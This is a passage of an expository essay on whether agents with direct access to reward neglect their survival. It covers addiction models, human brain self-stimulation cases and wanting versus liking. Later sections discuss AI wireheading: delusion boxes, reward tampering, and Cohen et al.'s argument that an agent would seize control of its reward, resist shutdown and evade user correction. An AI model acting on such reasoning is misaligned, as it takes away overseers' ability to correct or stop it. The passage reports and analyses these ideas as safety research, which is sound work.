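Redish's model implies that blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in 1969, should not occur when the reward is an addictive drug. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter then adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone because it already expects the food. In Redish's model, every dose of a drug produces a prediction error, so the animal should learn about the tone even if the light already predicts the drug.

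Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking, contrary to the prediction. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, wondered whether the model might hold only for animals that overvalue the drug. When they tested rats with both food and nicotine, all the rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. Since these rats showed normal blocking with food, they had no general defect in learning.

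Marks and colleagues (2010) tested whether further doses always raise a drug's value. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. If Redish's model were right, every dose, even a small one, would have made the remaining lever more valuable. The rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction, and Redish accepts the result as evidence against the model, at least for animals that are not addicted.

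The evidence is better for another of the model's predictions, that a trained animal will have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. A natural reward would leave only the surge at the cue. Aragona and colleagues (2009) observed both surges, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. This supports the claim that expectation does not cancel the drug's own surge, though it does not show that the surge makes the drug's value grow.

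The choice experiments are also a problem for the model as a general account. Twelve of Cantin and colleagues' rats had taken an average of about 1,300 doses of cocaine over six months, with sweet water available on other days or as an alternative. They still chose cocaine only about one time in ten. If each dose had added even a little to the value of cocaine, that value should have begun to approach the value of sweet water.

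The model may therefore describe a minority of animals. Redish notes that rats that choose cocaine over another reward also show other signs of overvaluing it, such as crossing an electric shock to reach it. As of his 2021 review, nobody knew whether these were the same rats that fail to show blocking.

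## What happens when people can stimulate their own brains?

Some people have stimulated their own brains so persistently that they neglected other things, but they often describe something closer to craving than to pleasure. A rat's choices show what it will work for but not whether it enjoys the result. People can say what the stimulation feels like, so their reports can be used to test the usual explanation of neglect, that pleasure drives out other needs. These reports come from people with serious illnesses, and researchers obtained some of the best-known ones unethically.

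### Robert Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University began recording patients' pleasurable responses to brain stimulation in 1952. His patients had electrodes in their brains because of illnesses such as schizophrenia and epilepsy. In an experiment that Bishop, Elder and Heath published in *Science* in 1963, one patient faced a choice much like that of the self-starving rats. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) describe the set-up in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*. The patient, a 35-year-old man, had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area, and could stimulate them with a lever and a button. The experimenters varied the current and which electrode each control activated.

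After the man had gone seven hours without eating, the experimenters brought in an attractive tray of food. He glanced at it repeatedly but kept pressing at the same rate, and said later that he had known he could stop to eat. Even after the experimenters switched off the current, he kept pressing at the same rate until they told him to stop. He then ate heartily.

The current cannot fully explain why he ignored the food, because he also ignored it when there was no current. In earlier tests he had pressed as many as 2,000 times without any current, whereas the first rat in Olds and Milner's lever box gave up after about seven presses. The man probably thought that the experimenters expected him to continue. He had also gone without food for only seven hours, which is not much more than missing a meal.

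Press rates are a poor measure of reward in people. Popular accounts say one of Heath's depressed patients pressed 1,500 times an hour, but that rate could reflect obedience as well as desire. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

José Delgado, another pioneer of brain stimulation, describes what appear to be the same two patients in his book *Physical Control of the Mind*. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small device that let him stimulate several sites in his brain and counted how often he chose each one. He most often pressed the button for a site in the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one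 and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it too. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation.

Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been repeatedly hospitalized for suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that the current brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. He protested whenever the experimenters took the device away, and begged to use it a few more times. The experimenters used these effects to try to make him heterosexual. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that they had him attempt sex with a prostitute. Heath believed that the treatment had worked,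 but The Next Web finds no evidence that it did.

Mind Hacks describes B-19 as consenting, but the experiment was still an abuse of a suicidal man who depended on his doctors. There is no sign of consent in the 1963 experiment. Koivuniemi and Otto point out that Bishop, Elder and Heath called their subject "clearly nonnormal" and never stated that he had agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. They class the experiment as mind control, by which they mean deliberately using brain stimulation to change someone's behaviour without consent.

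The same conditions weaken the evidence. Patients in Heath's care had reason to tell him what he hoped to hear, and he was not a cautious judge of his own results. He also claimed that blood from people with schizophrenia could produce its symptoms in others, a result other scientists could not replicate. It is also unclear which cells he stimulated. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* points out that his "septal region" included several neighbouring structures. The paper says Heath reported in 1964 that stimulation there had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but never produced an orgasm.

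### A woman who asked her family to take the control away

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her right thalamus to treat pain. The electrode was in a nucleus that relays touch and pain signals from the body. *The Erotic Button*, an online retelling, adds that she had severe sciatica from a slipped disc, took methadone for it, and had a history of alcohol abuse. Drugs, nerve surgery and an earlier electrode had brought no lasting relief.

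Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also caused erotic sensations. Mind Hacks quotes the doctors' description of what followed. The sensations were strongest when she left the stimulator on at 75 percent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, but they never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. Over the last two years the doctors describe, she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

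Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, the medical use of implanted electrodes. The case supports this, but the patient's neglect of her household had at least one other possible cause. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and numb, and her verbal abilities got worse. She was partly paralysed for much of the day and may have been unable to do the work, just as a rat on unlimited cocaine may stop eating because it is ill.

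The case also does not show self-starvation. The doctors' description mentions hygiene and family but not food, and she sometimes drank water compulsively, whereas Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats gave up drinking. *The Erotic Button* states that she eventually stopped eating, but it also puts the electrode on the wrong side of her brain. Inactivity does not have to lead to starvation. According to The Next Web, the researcher John Lilly reported in 1961 that a monkey preoccupied with its lever had become overweight.

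Her appeals to her family suggest that she understood the harm the device was doing to her. She took a sensible precaution, but she could undo it, and once the device was within reach again, knowing the harm was not enough to stop her. The argument for neglect may therefore apply even to some agents that can predict the consequences of their actions.

### When doctors set the current

In deep brain stimulation today, specially trained neurologists normally adjust the current and watch how the patient responds. The patient doesn't have to do anything to receive the stimulation. The same was true of Rossi and Stutz's rats during the playback, and they kept eating and drinking.

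Koivuniemi and Otto describe three cases suggesting that the same may be true of people. Doctors placed electrodes in one man's nucleus accumbens to treat anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but he became much less dependent on alcohol. A woman stimulated in another area for depression continued to relapse, but her anorexia symptoms disappeared. A third patient, whose electrodes were in the hypothalamus to treat obesity, kept gaining weight. There were only three patients, and their illnesses and electrode sites differed, but none appears to have given up food because of the stimulation.

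Heath later built a stimulator controlled by a timer rather than by the patient. It stimulated the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, for five minutes in every ten. Heath thought that this activated the brain's pleasure area indirectly. *The Orgasmic Brain* reports that the first patient to receive one soon stopped trying to slash himself and went home from hospital, but that the improvement did not last.

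Brain stimulation can affect motivation even when patients do not control it themselves. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. On the second day after surgery, he attacked hospital staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current. Some Parkinson's patients with such implants have become pathological gamblers. In these cases, the current seems to have made other things harder to resist, though the patients were not pursuing the current itself.

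Patients who can switch their own brain stimulators on and off may come to like doing so. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who found that turning his stimulator on and off gave him a morphine-like sensation, and he became fond of it.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting (being driven to get something) from liking (enjoying it). *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes their view that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that do not need dopamine. Wanting in this sense is an urge, not a judgement that something is worth having. A cue can trigger it, and its strength depends on both what the cue has come to predict and the current state of the dopamine system.

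The case of the woman with the electrode in her thalamus is hard to understand without a distinction like this. According to *The Erotic Button*, she called the feeling "pleasant discomfort", and Berridge commented that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description.

Drugs can also separate enjoyment from anticipation in people. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Naloxone reduced the pleasure they took in erotic pictures. It also reduced activity in several reward-related brain areas when the reward arrived, but not while they were waiting for it.

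To show that an animal can want something it does not like, an experimenter has to get it to pursue something unpleasant. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, did this with a metal rod that shocked rats when they touched it. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, the researchers used optogenetic laser stimulation to make cells fire in its central amygdala, a region that helps give things their motivational importance.

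Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with things that threaten them. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock, but usually returned within seconds or minutes, and many chewed the rod. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, the rats climbed over it. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

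Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid to get current, but two findings suggest that these rats were not putting up with the shocks to get the light. Only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the light when it came without shocks, and a rod that gave the same light but no shock was no more attractive to the stimulated rats than to the controls. The light seems to have strengthened the rats' attraction to things that already mattered to them. In another test, rats chose between sugar and cocaine, only one of which came with the light. By the fourth day they chose that one 87 percent of the time, while control rats chose the two about equally.

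Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed the attraction to the rod and found that stimulating only the amygdala cells with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce it. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for the controls. About 60 percent of the rats worked for the light alone, so the light is a more plausible motive here than in the earlier experiment. But the rats that would not work for it took nearly as many shocks as those that would. Any rat could also have kept the light on by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none avoided the shocks this way.

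The shocks probably still hurt. The rats in both experiments flinched, and they largely stopped touching the rod once the experimenters turned off the laser, as if they already knew it was unpleasant. Warlow and colleagues allow that the light may have dulled the pain for a few animals. They also think the rats were drawn to the rod and not to the pain, since they sometimes held back a paw as though to avoid a shock.

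These experiments show that an animal can pursue something intensely without appearing to enjoy it. They do not settle whether the self-starving rats enjoyed the current, because those rats had electrodes in a different part of the brain and worked for the current itself.

### When the current does feel good

Some stimulation does seem to be pleasant, and researchers other than Heath have reported this. Koivuniemi and Otto quote Delgado and two colleagues, who described a reserved epileptic patient who received current in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain. He talked more than twice as much as before, became friendly, made jokes and sang loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes. It followed stimulation of the caudate in three separate sessions, but not stimulation of other areas.

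Surgeons who stimulated the septal area to treat pain had mixed results. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a series of 19 patients, 12 of whom had partial relief. A weak current eased the pain, and a stronger one brought well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon reported flushing and nausea.

*Rewiring reward in addiction* (2026), a review of brain surgery for drug dependence, describes heroin-dependent patients whose brains surgeons electrically stimulated during an operation. The patients reported an intense euphoria like that of heroin.

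The current can bring pleasure, but the most pleasant stimulation may not be what keeps people pressing. Heath remarked that people do not stimulate themselves constantly as long as they are feeling good. The woman who turned her dial all day never reached an orgasm, and neither did the man with narcolepsy. Perhaps people stop pressing when a pleasure satisfies them, but continue when a sensation keeps making them expect more. B-19's case casts doubt on this, because he reported euphoria and still begged for more.

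Animal researchers have moved away from explaining self-stimulation by pleasure alone. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, note that the stimulation animals work for also makes them run about, sniff and try harder for other rewards. They define reward only by its effect on behaviour.

On that definition, the argument for neglect does not depend on pleasure. Its first premise, that the agent chooses what it expects to bring the most reward, requires only a signal that steers choice. Amounts of reward can then measure how strongly each option influences the animal's choice rather than how good it feels. Moynihan and Sandberg describe the pursuit of pleasure as winning out over finding food, which is a stronger claim than the argument requires or the evidence supports.

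If pleasure kept an animal at the lever, it should return to its food once pressing stopped being enjoyable. If wanting keeps it there, disappointment and even pain may not be enough to make it leave, and someone may have to switch off the current, as Warlow and colleagues did with the laser. "Reward" in the first premise also cannot mean whatever the agent judges to be best for it, because the woman who kept demanding her stimulator back had asked her family to limit her access to it.

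## Would a planning machine with direct access to reward neglect its survival?

A machine that plans far enough ahead would probably keep itself running, because it cannot collect more reward once it stops. Premise 2 of the argument for neglect, that the agent feeds for the reward in feeding, does not hold for such a machine, because it charges its battery so that it can keep pressing its lever. Foresight brings a different danger, because a machine that plans to keep collecting reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

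### How far ahead must the machine look?

An invented example shows how much foresight the machine needs. Pressing a lever gives the machine 1 unit of reward per time step. A full store of energy lasts N steps, and refilling it takes k steps, during which the machine cannot press the lever and so gets no reward. If the store runs out, the machine stops for good.

The machine can put off its decision until it has only k steps of energy left, just enough to refill. It can spend those steps refilling, or it can press until it stops. With a discount factor of γ, pressing to the end is worth

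1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If it refills, it earns nothing for k steps and can then press for a long time. When N is much larger than k, the pressing that follows is worth almost as much as pressing forever, which is 1/(1 − γ). But the machine has to wait k steps for it, so refilling is worth about γᵏ/(1 − γ) now. It is the better choice if

γᵏ/(1 − γ) > (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γᵏ > ½. In other words, the machine refills only if it values a reward k steps away at more than half of an immediate one.

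| Steps needed to refill | Discount factor above which the machine refills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

A machine with a discount factor of 0.99 refills only if it can do so in 68 steps or fewer. Shorter steps require a higher discount factor. A robot that chooses ten actions a second and needs an hour to charge has to wait 36,000 steps, so it would recharge only if its discount factor were above 0.99998. The threshold also rises when a full store runs out sooner. If the store lasts only twice as long as a refill takes, γᵏ must exceed about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

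The size of the lever's reward does not affect the machine's choice. If each press gave 1,000 units instead of one, both sides of the comparison would be a thousand times larger. Energy is valuable to this machine only because it allows more pressing, so a better lever makes energy more valuable by the same proportion. The rats were different because food had a value of its own, which a strong enough current could exceed.

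If refilling also brings some reward, the machine needs less foresight to choose it. Suppose each step of refilling gives half as much reward as a press. The machine then refills whenever γᵏ is above ⅓. Increasing the reward from the lever would move the threshold back towards ½, but never above it.

### A learner that never sees its own death

The calculation assumes that the machine knows an empty store ends all future reward. A simple trial-and-error learner may never discover this, because it learns only from what it survives. In all its experience, pressing has brought reward and refilling has interrupted it. Even a discount factor of 0.9999 will not keep it running if it has not learned what an empty store does to future reward.

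Tomasik expects reinforcement learners to have this problem unless they have something like boredom or get diminishing reward from the same source. Without such a limit, he writes, an agent may exploit one source until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. Premise 2 holds for this kind of learner because it refills only if refilling has been rewarding.

A machine can learn about death without dying. It might work out the danger from what it knows about batteries or from seeing other machines stop. Programmers can also let a program die many times in simulation and keep what it has learned each time, so that it can learn that no reward follows the last press.

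### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what very capable planners would do if they could falsify their own observations. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it.

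The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program for the box, and the box applies this program to whatever the world sends back. At first it passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, which differ only in what they try to maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to report the highest possible reward at every step.
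- The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers to succeed early. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box produce something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible descriptions of the world as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

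The reinforcement-learning agent may at first be unsure whether it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Doing without it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The last term generously allows that ordinary behaviour would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

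P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If ordinary behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. If ordinary behaviour earns 0.9, it must be about 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as necessary. If so, higher ordinary rewards delay its use of the box but prevent it only if they are already perfect. The comparison favours doing without the box, so an agent might start using it before reaching these levels of certainty.

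Ring and Orseau call these results "arguments" rather than proofs. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard agrees that the proofs are incomplete but accepts the conclusion about reward-maximisers. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), he calls the box a precise analogue of the rat's lever. But once the agent can die, it matters that Ring and Orseau's agent can program the box and act on the world in the same step, whereas a rat has to leave its food to press the lever.

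### When the agent can die

The agents described so far are immortal and risk nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's program inside the world, where other things could overwrite it. An agent "dies" when a change to its program stops it from pursuing its original aim. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step when its program is the original and 0 otherwise.

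They argue that in a simple case the reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the survival agent. While its program is intact, it can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. If something replaces the program, the reward drops to 0. The agent therefore maximises reward by preserving its program, and it has no other reason to care what happens in the world.

This equivalence depends on special assumptions. The agent knows its environment completely and acts optimally, although Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave in much the same way. Only one other program can replace the original, a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output zero. The agent therefore never has to consider a change that would leave it partly competent or still well rewarded. Finally, the agent falsifies only its reward and still receives true information about everything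 else.

An agent that still receives true information can see that its battery is low. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify their other observations too, so they may lose that warning, and direct reward could still cause fatal neglect. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before using the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because looking at the world helps it survive but leads to prediction errors.

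The box also takes none of the agent's time, so premise 4, that time spent on one activity is lost to the other, does not hold. In the refilling example, the machine gave up k steps of reward to refill. With a delusion box, it would receive full reward while refilling. Similarly, Rossi and Stutz's rats ate normally when they received the current without pressing for it.

If Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent could not refill its energy while using the box, its survival would again depend on how far ahead it looked. The agent counts all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later. With k steps of energy left and a large store to refill, it could collect k units of reward by using the box until it died. Refilling would earn nothing for the first k steps, so it would be better only if the agent looked more than 2k steps ahead.

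Even an agent built to survive may not be very good at it. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After a certain point the survival agent never tries that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful. A robot that lost power at a new charging station might likewise avoid the station forever, even after someone repaired it.

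### Guarding the reward against people

A machine that people can unplug has to consider them in its plans. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. The robot doesn't need to fear death or want power for its own sake. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose only goal is to press its reward lever.

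According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher warns that a machine might manipulate its reward signal directly. He also warns that a machine pursuing almost any goal might turn most resources into infrastructure, at people's expense. Bostrom argues that even a machine that already has unlimited direct reward might not be harmless, because it could use more resources to make the reward last longer and protect it from interruption.

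Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, set out such an argument in more detail. Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

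The agent can find out which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the first explanation and starts to maximise the number the camera sees. The designers wanted it to improve the world, but they could only tell it this by sending a signal, and no observation can rule out that sending the signal was itself the goal.

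In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, two of the researchers expect the agent to keep increasing the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. It would protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. Since more energy could always reduce the risk a little further, it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Rather than starve itself, the agent would take far too much care of its supplies.

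In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host of the podcast Hear This Idea raised the objection that the agent could simply change the number in its own memory. Cohen replied that the agent would expect people to notice and shut it down. A day of perfect reward followed by nothing is a poor outcome for an agent that plans over the long term, so it would also have to secure the computer.

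In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out far more confident that reward comes from the box than from the camera.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
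6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Cohen himself gives exceptions to several of these assumptions. A program that only plays chess would probably violate assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and people who run it. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he had to do so deliberately. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates assumption 4, because even a short experiment would use up much of the time it cares about.

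Short-sightedness therefore protects people from the agent, but the refilling example shows that it also makes the agent worse at looking after itself. A machine that ignores everything beyond the next minute has little reason to build a fortress or spend an hour charging. In machines, the added safety may outweigh this weakness, since people can charge the battery. But short-sightedness would also rule out many of the long tasks for which people want planning machines.

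Assumptions 5 and 6 are harder to judge. The podcast host pointed out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it would be hard, and he doesn't expect weaker agents to try, since failure would get them shut down. He also doubts that other AI systems would reliably protect people, because a very advanced agent could offer each of them maximal reward for not interfering. This reply works only if the other systems also aim to control their reward. Systems with different goals might have good reason to refuse.

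The agent also probably would not need all available energy. Suppose it has already reduced the risk of losing its reward to one in a million. Reducing that risk to one in ten million would increase its expected reward by less than a millionth. A pure maximiser would still do so if there were no penalty for using energy, but a small penalty could make it stop. Cohen says it is unclear how to build such a penalty into an agent. If the designers subtracted it from the reward signal, an agent that controlled the signal could remove the penalty.

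The conclusion is therefore much less certain than the first steps of the argument. A far-sighted reward-maximiser would plausibly protect its reward, but whether it would leave people nothing depends on how much power it could gain and what limits its designers had placed on it. The argument also assumes an agent that pursues its reward signal, which training may or may not produce.

### Judging a plan by present goals

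Some planners would turn down direct reward. Tomasik suggests that this depends on whether an agent judges an action by the goals it has before the action or by those it will have afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot gets one unit of reward per parcel and can either deliver 50 parcels or rewrite its reward program to report 1,000 units while it does nothing. The robot will deliver the parcels if it judges both options by its current program, which gives 50 units for delivering them and none for doing nothing. It will rewrite the program if it judges them by the new one, which gives 1,000 units for doing nothing and only 50 for delivering the parcels.

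In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, not a bodily state such as hunger. A system has a reason to preserve its goal because, if the goal changes, its future actions will no longer serve the original one.

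*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to make an agent's goals refer to the world instead of the signal. The agent first uses its observations and actions to build a model of the world. It then calculates utility, meaning how good things are by its own standards, from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is satisfied because he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him in the same way, because he knows films are make-believe.

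Such an agent has little reason to use a delusion box, because false observations would not improve the world and would make it harder for the agent to know what state the world was in. In his 2013 note, Hibbard uses the same reasoning to explain why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and the people close to him, and he predicts that the drug would stop him from valuing them.

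Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into two formulas. An agent that maximises reward gives an action a the value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

where s is a state of the world that the action might lead to, r is a reward the agent might observe there, and P stands for the agent's probabilities. The agent adds up all the possibilities. An agent that maximises utility uses

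V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

where u(s) is how good the state is. The observed reward does not appear in the second formula, so falsifying it gains the agent nothing. If both agents play chess, the first could do best by making its sensors report a win, but the second has to win on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. The first agent would enter the machine and the second would not.

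Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work through a case in which the reward program itself can change. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. What it does depends on how it plans:

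| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both |
| By its present reward program, allowing for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its present reward program, ignoring the effect of later changes | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

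Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of judging plans by the present program to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of themselves. An agent that judges plans this way would still have a reason to recharge, since it needs power to move diamonds. Charging has instrumental value for both this agent and the machine at the lever, and both need the same foresight to act on it. But once charged, this agent would go back to moving diamonds.

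### Where present goals are not enough

An agent that protects its present goals may protect them even when they are mistaken. The agent that avoided the user did not tamper with its reward, but it also escaped correction and kept collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its program will never change has no reason to avoid correction, but it also has no reason to protect its program from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make changes.

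Judging plans by present goals does not help if those goals are about the signal. If an agent now wants its camera to see a 1, holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it serves that goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat false inputs as a separate problem from changes to the reward program. Their solutions also rest on assumptions about the program, including that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

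Hibbard's approach makes goals refer to the world, but it requires designers to describe what matters before the agent has built its model. The agent must then find something in the model that fits the description, and if it finds nothing, it fails or keeps searching. Everitt and Hutter add that people may find it very hard to write down a vague goal such as making humans happy, particularly if they cannot interpret how the agent represents the world. Hibbard demonstrates his approach with two simple examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

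The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard notes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, even without direct access to reward, a robot could run out of power if it wrongly believed it was connected to its charger.

Designers could instead let the agent learn its goal from the rewards that people give it. But Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might tamper with the evidence about its goal to make it point to an easier one. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should make you more confident that there is some, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks this rule, because you know in advance that you will see milk.

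Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions after which the rewards it expects fit its beliefs about the true goal. They prove that this removes the incentive for wireheading in a model where the agent acts once and receives one reward. The proof requires two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the agent is not deluding itself, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in practice.

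Some writers doubt that capable machines would decline direct reward. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reviewed proposed solutions to wireheading and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, a post on an online forum, suggests that even an agent with goals about the world might wirehead if one part of its program became much more capable than the rest. That part might lead the agent to wirehead even though the agent as a whole had no reason to.

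People seem to have a similar weakness. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus asked her family to limit her access to the stimulator and then demanded it back. A planner that always protected its present goals would not have changed course in this way.

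## Does giving an artificial agent several needs protect it?

Having several needs can keep an artificial agent from pursuing one good at the expense of the others. It does not protect an agent that can reset its needs itself, and some agents neglect their needs even when they cannot reset them. The ideal planner that presses its lever and stops only to refill collects a reward that never loses its value. Designers can instead reward an agent only for relieving its needs, so that once it has enough of something, more of it brings no reward. Relieving hunger would then itself be the reward, so hunger would not have to compete with a separate one, as it does in premise 5 of the argument for neglect.

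### Reward as the fall in total need

Self-stimulation had badly damaged the theory that reward is the reduction of a drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived it in mathematical form. They describe an animal's body as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, temperature and water, each with a target. The total drive D measures how far all the levels together are from their targets:

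D = (|target₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |target₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m set how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an action that increases the drive gives a negative reward. If n is 2 and m is 1, reducing a shortfall from 3 to 2 lowers the drive from 9 to 4 and gives a reward of 5. Reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of only 1, so the same amount of food gives a hungrier animal more reward.

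This homeostatic reward has an upper limit. Suppose an animal's drive starts at 8, falls to 5, rises to 9 and falls to 2. Its rewards are 3, −4 and 7, which add up to 6, the difference between the first drive and the last. The intermediate values always cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The total reward is a telescoping sum, equal to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Since the drive cannot fall below zero, the total can never exceed the starting drive. An animal cannot increase its total reward by starving itself and then eating a large meal, because it loses as much reward while getting hungry as it gains by eating.

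Without discounting, however, the animal would not care when it ate, as long as it ended up full. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting solves this problem. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total becomes

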